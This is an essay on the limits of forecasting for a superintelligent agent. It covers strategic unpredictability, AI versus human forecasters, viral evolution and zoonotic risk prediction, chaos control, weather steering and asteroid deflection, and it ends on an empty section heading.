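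The prediction is right if only the predictor finishes, but the predictor has to guess if only the woman does. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor could meet someone able to evade it, but Scriven needed a person whose actions no possible predictor could foresee. Scriven could give the woman unlimited time, but a predictor might have unlimited time too, and then neither would finish.

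Their reply succeeds, and it makes Scriven's argument depend on who has more computing power. A person could not out-calculate a superintelligence, so Scriven's strategy would fail against one, though tossing a coin would still work. A second superintelligence with more computing power than the first could use Scriven's strategy.

A predictor can also win by having a source of information that the other side doesn't know about. Scriven advised saving such a source for when a great deal is at stake. Acting on a secret forecast can reveal that it exists, and the opponent will then change behaviour or start choosing at random.

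### Learning from an opponent's past moves

Players who meet repeatedly can try to learn from each other's behaviour. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) prove that this fails in some games, whatever learning method the players use. The players are perfectly rational, but neither knows how much the other values each outcome.

Matching pennies shows why learning to predict an opponent is difficult. A rational player who thinks the opponent is even slightly more likely to show heads should play the one best reply every time. The opponent can notice this and switch, which makes the first player's forecast wrong. Foster and Young show that in such games the predicted probabilities are substantially wrong some fraction of the time, however long the players keep learning.

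The theorem covers players who see only each other's past actions, so it doesn't apply to a spy who reads the opponent's plans. It also doesn't imply that all rational people are unpredictable. For example, drivers who want to avoid a crash soon learn which side of the road everyone uses.

Economists often predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. By 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng had proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, even for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the obvious way to reach it may take exponentially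 many steps. Finding the kind of solution that Brouwer's theorem guarantees is also PPAD-complete, so a correct public forecast of many linked quantities may exist but take too much computation to find.

Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for PPAD-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. However, a fast method can find exact equilibria in two-player games where one player gains exactly what the other loses, such as matching pennies. Players also face the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. A superintelligence might therefore predict ordinary people better by studying what they usually do than by calculating what perfectly rational people would do.

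### How predictable individual lives are

People can be hard to predict even when they aren't reacting to a forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15. The teams had thousands of facts about each of some 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and the outcomes for about half of them.

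The researchers scored predictions for the other families by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11 percent smaller than it would be if you always predicted the average. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple one with four variables.

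These families never saw the forecasts, so reactions to the forecasts cannot explain the failure. The surveys may have missed important facts, and later events, such as a new teacher or an illness, may have changed the children's lives. A superintelligence with richer data could probably do better, but 160 teams got similar results from the same data, which suggests that better methods alone would have added little.

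### AI systems and expert forecasters

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) recounts Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock later identified a group of "superforecasters" who did much better on questions about the following months. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. So the earlier experts were far from the limit of what people could predict.

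AI systems have now roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The table is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Tournament | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
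| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, down from nine in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

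ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result with weaker evidence. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

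Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't prove that a system can work out an answer without the market price.

The live Metaculus results are better evidence of parity, and they show no sign of a ceiling on accuracy. The AI team improved by almost 20 points in about a year, and later tournaments will show whether it pulls ahead. But typical questions are about how many cars Tesla will deliver or whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. Few people involved in the events being forecast have any reason to find out the forecast and defeat it, so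 a good score is only weak evidence of skill against an opponent.

Defenders also need conditional forecasts, such as how an enemy will respond if they close a border. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the open problems for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because defenders see only the result of the choice they make. If the border stays open, nobody learns whether the forecast about closing it was right.

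### Which behaviour remains open to forecasting

Large groups are often predictable because individual surprises cancel out. If a million commuters each have an independent 30 percent chance of taking the train, the number who take it will usually be within about 1,000 of 300,000. This fails when something affects everyone at once, such as a strike or a rumour. Habits are also predictable, as long as people have no reason to break them. A shop can predict its bread sales well because its customers don't know the forecast and wouldn't care if they did.

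Forecasts are less reliable after a defender changes the situation. Once a bank blocks one kind of fraud, its records of past fraud become a poor guide to what criminals will try next. Retraining the bank's fraud model on newer cases helps if criminals adapt slowly, but it always comes after the first successful attacks. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, retraining after the first case would be too late.

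A secret attack by a few people is the hardest case to forecast. The attackers can choose the target and date at random at the last moment. Their preparations are easier to detect, because they may need to buy materials, recruit helpers or practise. A superintelligence might notice signs that human investigators miss, but it would have to avoid accusing innocent people. Suppose ten people in a country of ten million are planning attacks, and a system flags 99 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about ten attackers and 10,000 innocent people, and it could still miss an attacker who had left no trace.

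## New pathogens and how they evolve

Viruses adapt to countermeasures too, although they have no intentions. When vaccines or past infections make people immune to one variant, natural selection favours mutations that escape that immunity. Forecasters try to predict this process and which new viruses will pass from animals to people. The table lists four such forecasts, from easiest to hardest.

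| Forecast | Current skill | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which known variants will spread next season | Off by about 20 percentage points on average, a year ahead | Uncertain growth rates and new mutations |
| Which mutations will escape immunity | Half of one model's top predictions appeared within about three years | No dates and no combinations |
| Which animal viruses could infect people | One tool ranks the right virus of a pair higher 73 percent of the time | Few known examples |
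| When and where a pandemic will start | Only likely regions and long-run odds | Chance and unobserved infections |

### Next season's influenza

The World Health Organization chooses the strains for an influenza vaccine about 12 months before the peak of the season it is meant for. Manufacturers need six to eight of those months to develop the vaccine, which they usually grow in chicken eggs. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) measures how well forecasts work over such periods for A/H3N2, the fastest-evolving type of seasonal influenza.

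Forecasters group related viruses into variants called clades. They use genetic sequences to estimate each clade's current share of infections and its growth relative to the others, then project the shares forward. If variant A causes 10 percent of infections and variant B causes the rest, A's future share depends on how long the ratio of A to B takes to double.

| Doubling time | A's share after 6 months | A's share after 12 months |
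|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 47 percent | 88 percent |
| 3 months | 31 percent | 64 percent |
| 4 months | 24 percent | 47 percent |

If the forecaster knows only that the doubling time is between two and four months, the possible shares span 23 percentage points after six months and 41 after a year. New mutations during the year add to the error.

Huddleston and Bedford tested forecasts on viruses collected between 2005 and 2019. For clades that started with a share of at least 10 percent, the 12-month forecasts were off by 20 percentage points on average and by 78 in the worst cases. The average error was 15 points at six months and 10 at three. Manufacturers can produce messenger RNA vaccines faster, which could reduce the forecast period to six months.

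Laboratories took about three months on average to publish a virus's sequence, and cutting this to one month did not improve the 12-month forecasts. Huddleston and Bedford suspect that their model overrates large clades and that the extra data made the error worse. When they replaced the model's growth estimates with ones calculated from what happened later, the shorter delay did help, though only about a quarter as much as faster vaccine production.

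Choosing a good vaccine strain is easier than predicting what will happen to each clade. In the 2020 study *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, the best model correctly predicted growth 52 percent of the time and decline 58 percent of the time. Yet on half of the test dates, the strain it picked was among the 1 percent most similar to the viruses that circulated a year later.

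AI may improve the choice of strains for flu vaccines. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025) introduced VaxSeer, which predicts which strains will dominate and how well a vaccine would match them. According to MIT, VaxSeer's H3N2 choices beat the WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. This retrospective test measured how well antibodies recognise a virus in the laboratory. *FluEvoFormer*, which uses a similar score, cautions that such a score does not directly measure protection against illness.

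In the 2025–26 season, a heavily mutated H3N2 variant called subclade K spread after the WHO had chosen the strains for the Northern Hemisphere vaccine. Antibodies from ferrets recognised it poorly, so scientists feared a severe season. But *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* estimated that vaccination reduced the risk of influenza A illness by 25 to 45 percent, about as much as in other seasons.

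Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* reports a likely reason. Most blood samples from a group of 243 people already contained antibodies that recognised the variant. Laboratory ferrets have usually been exposed to influenza only once, while people have been exposed many times. However, *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* found that human blood neutralised subclade K less well than the vaccine strain. The ferret tests therefore correctly showed that the variant had an advantage, but they exaggerated the danger.

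Wider testing of human blood could also improve forecasts of which strains will spread. *High-throughput neutralization measurements correlate strongly with evolutionary success of human influenza strains* found that the H3N2 strains that grew fastest in 2023 were those that many people had few antibodies against. Tests on pooled blood predicted growth less accurately, because averaging across people hides those with little protection.

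### Mutations that escape immunity

Forecasts of variants' shares cover only existing variants. In *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (2023), Thadani, Gurev and colleagues tried to identify dangerous mutations of the COVID-19 virus before anyone had seen them. For each mutation, their model, EVEscape, multiplies the estimated probabilities that the virus still functions, that antibodies can reach the changed part, and that the change weakens antibody binding.

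The team trained EVEscape only on data from before 2020 and tested it on the part of the virus that attaches to human cells. By May 2023, half of the mutations it ranked in the top tenth had appeared more than 100 times. Laboratory experiments with antibodies from patients did about as well, at 46 percent, but weren't available until 17 months into the pandemic. The figure for an older computer model was 24 percent.

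Only 3 percent of EVEscape's top predictions had appeared by December 2020, but half had appeared by 2023. The list gave no dates, and nobody could tell in advance which half would appear by then. The rest may appear later or never.

Specht, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees*, trained a newer model, antiGen, on the virus's family tree, using 7.8 million sequences from before 2023. They then tested it on changes that arose later. The top tenth of its predictions captured at least 5.5 percentage points more of those changes than any rival model's top tenth.

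Specht and colleagues trained only on data from before 2021 and tried to predict which new mutations would later become common. A simple statistical model did best, beating EVEscape by about 30 percent. It combined how often each site changes with how often each kind of change occurs. A year of observations from the pandemic was more useful than EVEscape's more elaborate analysis of older viruses, but such observations are not available in the first months of a pandemic.

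Specht and colleagues also distinguish between predicting what a mutation does, whether it will occur, and whether it will spread. Once a variant has appeared, vaccine makers mostly need to predict what its mutations do. *Predictive modeling of immune escape and antigenic grouping of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Nasir, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Moderna that estimates how far a new variant escapes immunity, so the company can start work before officials choose a strain. The method's estimates agreed with later laboratory data.

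### What forecasters could have known about Omicron

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 in November 2021. It had more than 30 changes in its spike protein, the part of the virus that most COVID-19 vaccines target. It did not descend from Delta, which then dominated worldwide, and its closest known relatives had circulated more than a year earlier. Nobody has settled where it evolved in the meantime. The main suggestions are a long infection in someone with weak immunity, spread in a population with little sequencing, and spread in animals.

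A method that projects variants' current shares could not have predicted Omicron, because a variant nobody has observed starts with a share of zero. Lists of likely mutations were more useful, since EVEscape gives high scores to most of the mutations in the worrying variants. But a list of 100 mutations contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ sets of 15, and EVEscape could not have predicted which set would arise.

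Thadani and colleagues report that Omicron's first form, BA.1, had the highest score of all the new strains from the two weeks in which it emerged. Computing the score required one observed sequence, and the team published the result two years later. BA.1 may also have ranked high partly because it had unusually many mutations, since a strain's score combines the scores of all its mutations. The team also compared variants with random sequences that had equally many mutations. They list eight variants that scored in the top 1 percent, including several later forms of Omicron but not BA.1.

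Even a system that correctly flagged Omicron from its first sequence would have given little time to respond, because the variant dominated in many countries within about two months and the first vaccines adapted to it arrived in August and September 2022. People could reasonably have expected some variant to escape immunity, and could have recognised Omicron as a strong candidate once it appeared. No method available at the time could have predicted its date of emergence, origin or full set of mutations.

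### Cataloguing animal viruses

Many new human diseases come from animals, and a virus is zoonotic if it can pass from animals to people. PREDICT, a US-funded programme, searched for such viruses for eight years in 35 countries. It found more than 1,000 new ones, according to the review *Spillover*.

*Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson and colleagues, 2018) presented the Global Virome Project, which proposed a far larger search. The project initially aimed to characterise 99 percent of the zoonotic viruses with epidemic potential, according to *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*. Supporters hoped that knowing these viruses in advance would help people predict and prevent outbreaks and respond to them faster.

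Estimates of the number of undiscovered viruses differ widely. *Predicting hosts based on early SARS-CoV-2 samples and analyzing the 2020 pandemic* cites an estimate of 1.67 million in mammals, birds and other important hosts, of which 631,000 to 827,000 could infect people. *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, which the virologist Edward Holmes co-wrote in 2021, cites a more recent estimate of 40,000 in mammals, including 10,000 that may be zoonotic. Finding 1.67 million viruses at PREDICT's pace would take about 13,000 years, and finding 40,000 would take about 320 years. A larger project would be faster, but viruses would keep evolving while it ran.

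In *Pandemics* (2018), Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen had already criticised the plan and argued for spending the money on surveillance instead of prediction. The health-policy organisation KFF quotes their view that "no amount of DNA sequencing" can reveal when or where the next outbreak will appear (KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*). They expected broad surveys of animal viruses to advance biology but do little to prevent outbreaks, and preferred to watch for new infections in people.

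Carlson, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *The future of zoonotic risk prediction*, defend prediction. They concede that individual outbreaks are unpredictable but argue that outbreaks still follow patterns, because a few groups of viruses cross into people most often. For example, a 2017 study predicted that most undiscovered relatives of the SARS virus would be in southern China and southeast Asia, which fits the likely origin of the COVID-19 virus. Carlson and colleagues also point out that models are now more accurate than sceptics once thought they would become.

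Such models are hard to test fairly. SpillOver, a public tool that grew out of PREDICT, ranked 887 animal viruses using 31 risk factors. Its developers thought the ranking was validated by the fact that the top 12 viruses had all infected people. But Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, found that eight of the factors depended on already knowing that a virus had infected people or spread among them. With all 31 factors, a human virus outranked a non-human one in 94 percent of pairs. Without those eight, the figure fell to 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

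SpillOver's treatment of the COVID-19 virus has the same flaw. The tool initially ranked it second, behind Lassa virus, and moved it to first after more pandemic data came in. Budeski and Lipsitch suggest a better test, which would score viruses using only what people knew before each past spillover. They admit that reconstructing this knowledge could be hard.

A virus's ability to infect people is also a poor measure of danger. The 2026 survey *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province Reveals Diverse Pathogens* used a tool that predicts risk from genetic sequences alone, and a new anellovirus ranked highest. Most people already carry anelloviruses, and nobody has shown that they cause disease. The survey describes such tools as preliminary.

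A ranking tool with a modest success rate can still help laboratories decide which viruses to study first. It is much less useful for choosing vaccine targets, because if 700,000 viruses could infect people, the riskiest 1 percent would still number 7,000. Holmes and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on forecasting outbreaks, while the patterns that Carlson and colleagues describe help most in deciding where to put surveillance.

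### Chance in the first infections

Even a virus that spreads well among people usually needs luck at the start. Suppose each infected person has an 80 percent chance of infecting nobody and a 20 percent chance of infecting ten others. On average, each case leads to two more, so a large outbreak grows quickly. But if the first person infects nobody, the outbreak ends at once. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one person eventually dies out. Then

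q = 0.8 + 0.2q¹⁰,

because after ten new infections, all ten chains have to die out separately. The solution below 1 is about 0.83, so five out of six introductions of this virus disappear without any intervention.

A forecaster who knew everything about the virus could say only that each introduction had a 17 percent chance of taking off. To do better, they would have to know whom the first patient would meet. The overall outcome of many introductions is easier to predict. If the virus enters the human population ten separate times, the chance that at least one outbreak takes off is 84 percent.

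The same is true once a single introduction has produced ten new cases, since the chance that all their chains die out is only about 16 percent. Detecting that first cluster therefore raises the forecast chance of continued spread from 17 to 84 percent, which more knowledge of animal viruses could not do. This supports the argument for surveillance, although the warning comes only after the virus has started to spread.

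### When mutations interact

The number of possible viruses is enormous. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of building block, so a protein 200 blocks long has about 10²⁶⁰ possible sequences, according to *Machine Learning-Driven Simulations of the SARS-CoV‑2 Fitness Landscape from Deep Mutational Scanning*. Most of these don't matter to a forecaster, because evolution starts from an existing virus and usually changes it a little at a time. A 200-block protein has only 3,800 possible single changes and about 7.2 million possible pairs of changes, but it has about 10⁴¹ possible combinations of 15 changes.

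A mutation can be harmful in one virus and helpful in another, so a forecaster can't just measure the effects of the 3,800 single changes and add them up. Biologists picture this as a fitness landscape, in which each genetic sequence has a height that represents how well it reproduces. The table gives an invented landscape with three sites, each either original (0) or mutated (1).

| Sequence | Fitness |
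|---|---|
| 000 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 |
| 011 | 3 |
| 111 | 4 |
| 110 | 5 |
| 010, 100 and 101 | 0 |

The fittest sequence, 110, is two mutations away from 000, but either mutation alone reduces fitness to zero. Someone who tested only single mutations on the original virus would have no reason to expect the pair to be the best combination. A population can still reach 110 through single mutations that each increase fitness, but this takes four steps because it must first gain the mutation at the third position and then lose it at the end.

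Many landscapes also have local peaks, which are sequences that no single mutation improves even though fitter ones exist elsewhere. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* explains that on complex landscapes, evolution is likely to end at a local peak rather than the highest one. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules can determine* modelled ten kinds of RNA landscape. In most kinds, local peaks made up less than 1 percent of sequences on average. Where they made up more, populations reached the highest peak less often.

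### Peaks that evolution cannot reach in time

On some landscapes, evolution cannot reach even a local peak quickly, though biologists used to assume it always could. Artem Kaznatcheev proved this limit in 2019, in "Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution". The winding path in the table gives an idea of why. With seven sites instead of three, such a path can have 50 steps, and the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of sites.

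Kaznatcheev's result is stronger than this example. A population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time can need a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial, even on a landscape with only one peak and no pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak quickly. This second result assumes that no fast method exists for PLS, a class of problems in which the task is to find a solution that no small change improves. Most theorists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

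If a virus's fitness landscape is hard in this sense, forecasters can't assume that the virus will soon reach a peak and stop adapting. They also can't expect a general program to calculate quickly where the virus's evolution will end, because such a program would solve the hard search problem.

The theorem does not rule out predicting next season's variants. Checking 3,800 single mutations takes little computation if their effects are known, however far away the peak is. Kaznatcheev also left open how common hard landscapes are in nature. His landscapes are fixed, but a real virus's landscape changes as people become immune, so the peak may move before the virus gets near it.

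The theorem doesn't rule out a pandemic either, because a virus can cause one while far below its fitness peak, just as a delivery firm can make money with routes that aren't optimal.

### Missing data, chance and computation

Of these obstacles, computation currently matters least. A simple statistical model beat EVEscape after one year of pandemic data, and people misjudged subclade K because ferret blood was a poor substitute for human blood. More processors would not have fixed either problem. Computing power would matter more if someone could calculate from physics how a set of mutations changes a virus's behaviour in the body, but nobody has a model accurate enough to make the calculation worthwhile.

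Missing data limits the first three forecasts most. Scientists know only a few hundred zoonotic viruses, a small sample for learning what makes a virus dangerous, and they have studied some groups far more than others. A superintelligence could learn more from these viruses and decide which animals, places and blood samples to test next, but it would still have to wait for people or machines to collect the samples. As with software flaws, it couldn't certify that no dangerous virus remained.

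Chance limits long-range forecasts, and more data or computation is unlikely to remove that limit. A new variant depends on which mutations occur in which patient, and a pandemic depends on whom the first few patients meet. A superintelligence might correctly calculate that a region has a 2 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic, but still be unable to predict the year. Deliberate attacks would make even those odds less reliable, because they need not follow the patterns of natural outbreaks.

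## Steering events instead of predicting them

A driver doesn't need to forecast every gust of wind, because small turns of the wheel keep the car in its lane. Critics of the arguments from chaos and complexity say that an agent likewise doesn't need to forecast the events it can control.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

Many writers trace this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and quote him as saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) presents the words as von Neumann's own. But according to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, they are the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950.

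Von Neumann did hold this view, whatever his exact words were. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) notes that he listed weather modification as a possible result when he applied for money to run the first computer forecasts. Dyson recalled that von Neumann wanted to use computers to find unstable parts of the atmosphere and aircraft to nudge them with smoke, and that he expected routine weather control in the 1960s.

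In lectures in 1985, Dyson called this a mistake. He argued that a small push on a chaotic system leads only to another chaotic motion, never to a stable one. Five years later, three researchers at the University of Maryland showed that his claim isn't always true.

### Controlling a chaotic system step by step

Chaotic systems typically contain infinitely many repeating motions, but these are unstable, so the system soon leaves any it comes near. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold a system on one of them with small, well-timed changes to a single setting.

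Dubé and Després illustrate the method with the logistic map, a simple model of a population that changes from year to year:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r is the setting the controller can change. At r = 3.8, x moves chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. If x were exactly 1 − 1/r (about 0.7368), it would stay there, but any small error e becomes about −1.8e at the next step and keeps growing.

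Raising r by a small amount p adds about 0.194p to the next value of x. The next error is therefore about −1.8e + 0.194p, and the controller can cancel it by choosing p = 9.28e. The table starts from x = 0.74.

| Step | x with r fixed at 3.8 | x with corrections | Corrected r for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7400 | 0.7400 | 3.8293 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.7368 | 3.7992 |
| 2 | 0.7470 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
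| 4 | 0.7692 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |
| 8 | 0.9475 | 0.7368 | 3.8000 |

If the controller can change r by at most 1 percent, it can do this only when x is within about 0.004 of the target. It leaves r alone until the chaotic motion brings x that close, which would happen about once in 100 steps if x visited all parts of its range equally often. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait is longer when the permitted corrections are smaller.

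The controller never predicts more than one step ahead. Even if its measurements of x are off by 0.001, it can hold x within about 0.002 of the target for as long as it keeps making corrections. An uncorrected forecast that started near the target with the same error would be off by roughly 0.2 after nine steps.

The method doesn't require the system's equations either, because the controller can estimate the target and the effect of each correction from past measurements. Within a year, experimenters used it on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field, and they could switch the ribbon between two repeating motions at will. Ott and colleagues saw chaos as an advantage, because small adjustments can switch a chaotic system between many different motions, while a stable system would need large adjustments.

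Dubé and Després wrote that von Neumann's dream had become reality. That was true of the ribbon but not of the weather, which has far more variables and no convenient setting to adjust.

### Pinball players and short forecasts

Heninger and Johnson argued that nobody can plan a pinball strategy that works consistently, because nobody can predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces. Critics answer that skilled players do play consistently well, by catching the ball with a flipper, holding it still and aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Each catch removes the accumulated error, so the player only has to predict the next shot. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table.

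A player who cared only about the score could also move the ball with a magnet or tamper with the machine. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a more ordinary example of changing the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location.

Fast action can also make up for poor prediction. If the pivot of a rigid pendulum vibrates up and down quickly enough, the pendulum can stand upright without anyone measuring or predicting its motion.

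Critics add that if chaos stopped a superintelligence from carrying out complex plans, it should stop people too, yet people have built cities and landed on the Moon. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much more, sceptics would need evidence that people have already found most of what is predictable or controllable. Heninger and Johnson's calculation doesn't provide that evidence, though it does rule out plans that depend on launching the ball once and leaving it alone.

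Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, used a mathematical model to study how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can adapt. In each period an agent chooses a number X, such as a level of production, while the best choice θ varies. The agent's loss is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X_previous)².

The first term penalises a poor choice and the second penalises changing course. Because the second term grows with the square of the change, a sudden change adds a larger penalty than a gradual one. Early warnings therefore help by leaving time to change gradually.

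The agent also has a fixed amount of forecast accuracy to divide among all future periods. In the 2018 draft of the paper, Millner and Heyen found that the agent should put most of this accuracy into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those more than ten periods ahead, even when changing course is very expensive. Distant periods eventually become near ones, so the agent can use later forecasts to correct earlier mistakes.

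This result depends on the agent being able to adjust. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, contrasts this with farmers, who can't change their crop if the weather turns out badly two months after planting. Millner and Heyen also assume that the agent's actions don't affect the environment and that a mistake does the same harm whatever the state of the world. Their model therefore excludes irreversible disasters, for which an early warning may matter most.

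### What steering requires

Weather control shows how hard it is to meet the conditions for steering a large system. From 1962 to 1981 Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide from aircraft, but nobody could confirm that this weakened them. According to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050.

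The most encouraging evidence comes from simulation. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken a simulated cyclone slightly by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Every hour for three days, a program used noisy measurements and 100 one-hour forecasts to decide where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The cyclone weakened in five of six runs, all but the one with the smallest interventions. Changing less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time could be enough, whereas an earlier study found that cooling the ocean would require about 100,000.

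The program had hourly measurements from points ten kilometres apart, far more than forecasters have in a real storm. It also removed as much vapour as a 25 to 50 percent cut in evaporation would, and there is no practical way to do that at sea. Sawada and colleagues mention chemical films that reduce evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work in the open ocean or what harm they would do.

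Smaller nudges don't avoid the problem. A nudge of size s changes the weather by about s·e^(λt) after time t, but an error of size δ in the measured starting state grows at the same rate. If s is smaller than δ, the controller can't tell whether the nudge will help or harm. The flap of a butterfly's wings might prevent a hurricane, but choosing the right flap would require measuring the atmosphere precisely enough to detect disturbances that small.

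Finding the best nudge also takes a lot of computation. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports that tiny, well-timed nudges work in toy models but that optimising them in a full model of the atmosphere isn't practical. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* searches for nudges in faster AI weather models instead. Since several such models lack a realistic butterfly effect, a nudge that works in one of them may fail in the real atmosphere.

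Controlling only part of a chaotic system brings back a time limit. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers a controller that tries to keep the weather in one region close to a desired pattern. Differences from that pattern grow outside the region and flow back in, so control lasts for only about

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in / (bE_out)].

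Here E_in and E_out are the starting differences inside and outside the region, λ is their natural growth rate, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. As in the forecasting formula, the gains are logarithmic, so making the controller ten times stronger extends control by at most 2.3 Lyapunov times.

Sawada tested this on a chaotic equation in two dimensions. With enough controls across the whole area, the system followed the desired pattern. When the same controls were confined to 1/256 of the area, they worked only briefly. They worked longer when the desired pattern differed from the natural one mainly inside that region, so a controller does better with a target close to what would happen anyway.

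Anyone steering events in one region still has to predict the side effects outside it. In a chaotic atmosphere, weakening one storm changes the details of all later weather, and nobody can tell whether the next hurricane would have happened without the intervention. People also react to control, as they do to forecasts. A country that turns a storm away from its own coast may send it towards a neighbour, which might retaliate.

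### Asteroids and earthquakes

The conditions for steering hold for a large asteroid that astronomers have tracked for years, but not for earthquakes.

| Condition | Well-tracked asteroid | Large earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| A way to act | Hitting it with a spacecraft | Pumping fluid into or out of the rock, with uncertain results |
| Good observation | Telescopes and radar | Few measurements of stress at depth |
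| A known target | Any path that misses Earth and avoids keyholes | No known safe way to release the stress |
| Time to correct mistakes | Often years | Seconds once the rupture starts |

In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Changing an asteroid's speed along its path around the Sun by one centimetre per second shifts its position after ten years by roughly 9,500 kilometres, more than Earth's radius.

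A close flyby can make steering an asteroid even easier, because its path afterwards is very sensitive to small changes made beforehand. The same sensitivity makes that path hard to predict. A spacecraft arriving ten years before the 2029 flyby of Apophis could have moved it a kilometre by then, and so out of a keyhole 600 metres wide, by changing the asteroid's speed by only about a thousandth of a millimetre per second.

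Steering an asteroid still depends on prediction. Engineers need an accurate orbit years ahead and must check that the push won't send the asteroid into another keyhole. Nobody could have deflected 2024 YR4 before its 2024 flyby, because astronomers discovered it two days afterwards.

Around 1970, researchers at the Rangely oil field in Colorado turned small earthquakes on and off by changing the fluid pressure underground. But a magnitude 8 earthquake releases about as much energy as a million magnitude 4 earthquakes, so small ones can't safely release the stress on a large fault. Since nobody can tell which small slips will stay small, trying to release the stress might set off the earthquake it was meant to prevent. People can instead limit the damage by strengthening buildings and keeping hospitals away from faults.

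### Winning a contest and guaranteeing safety

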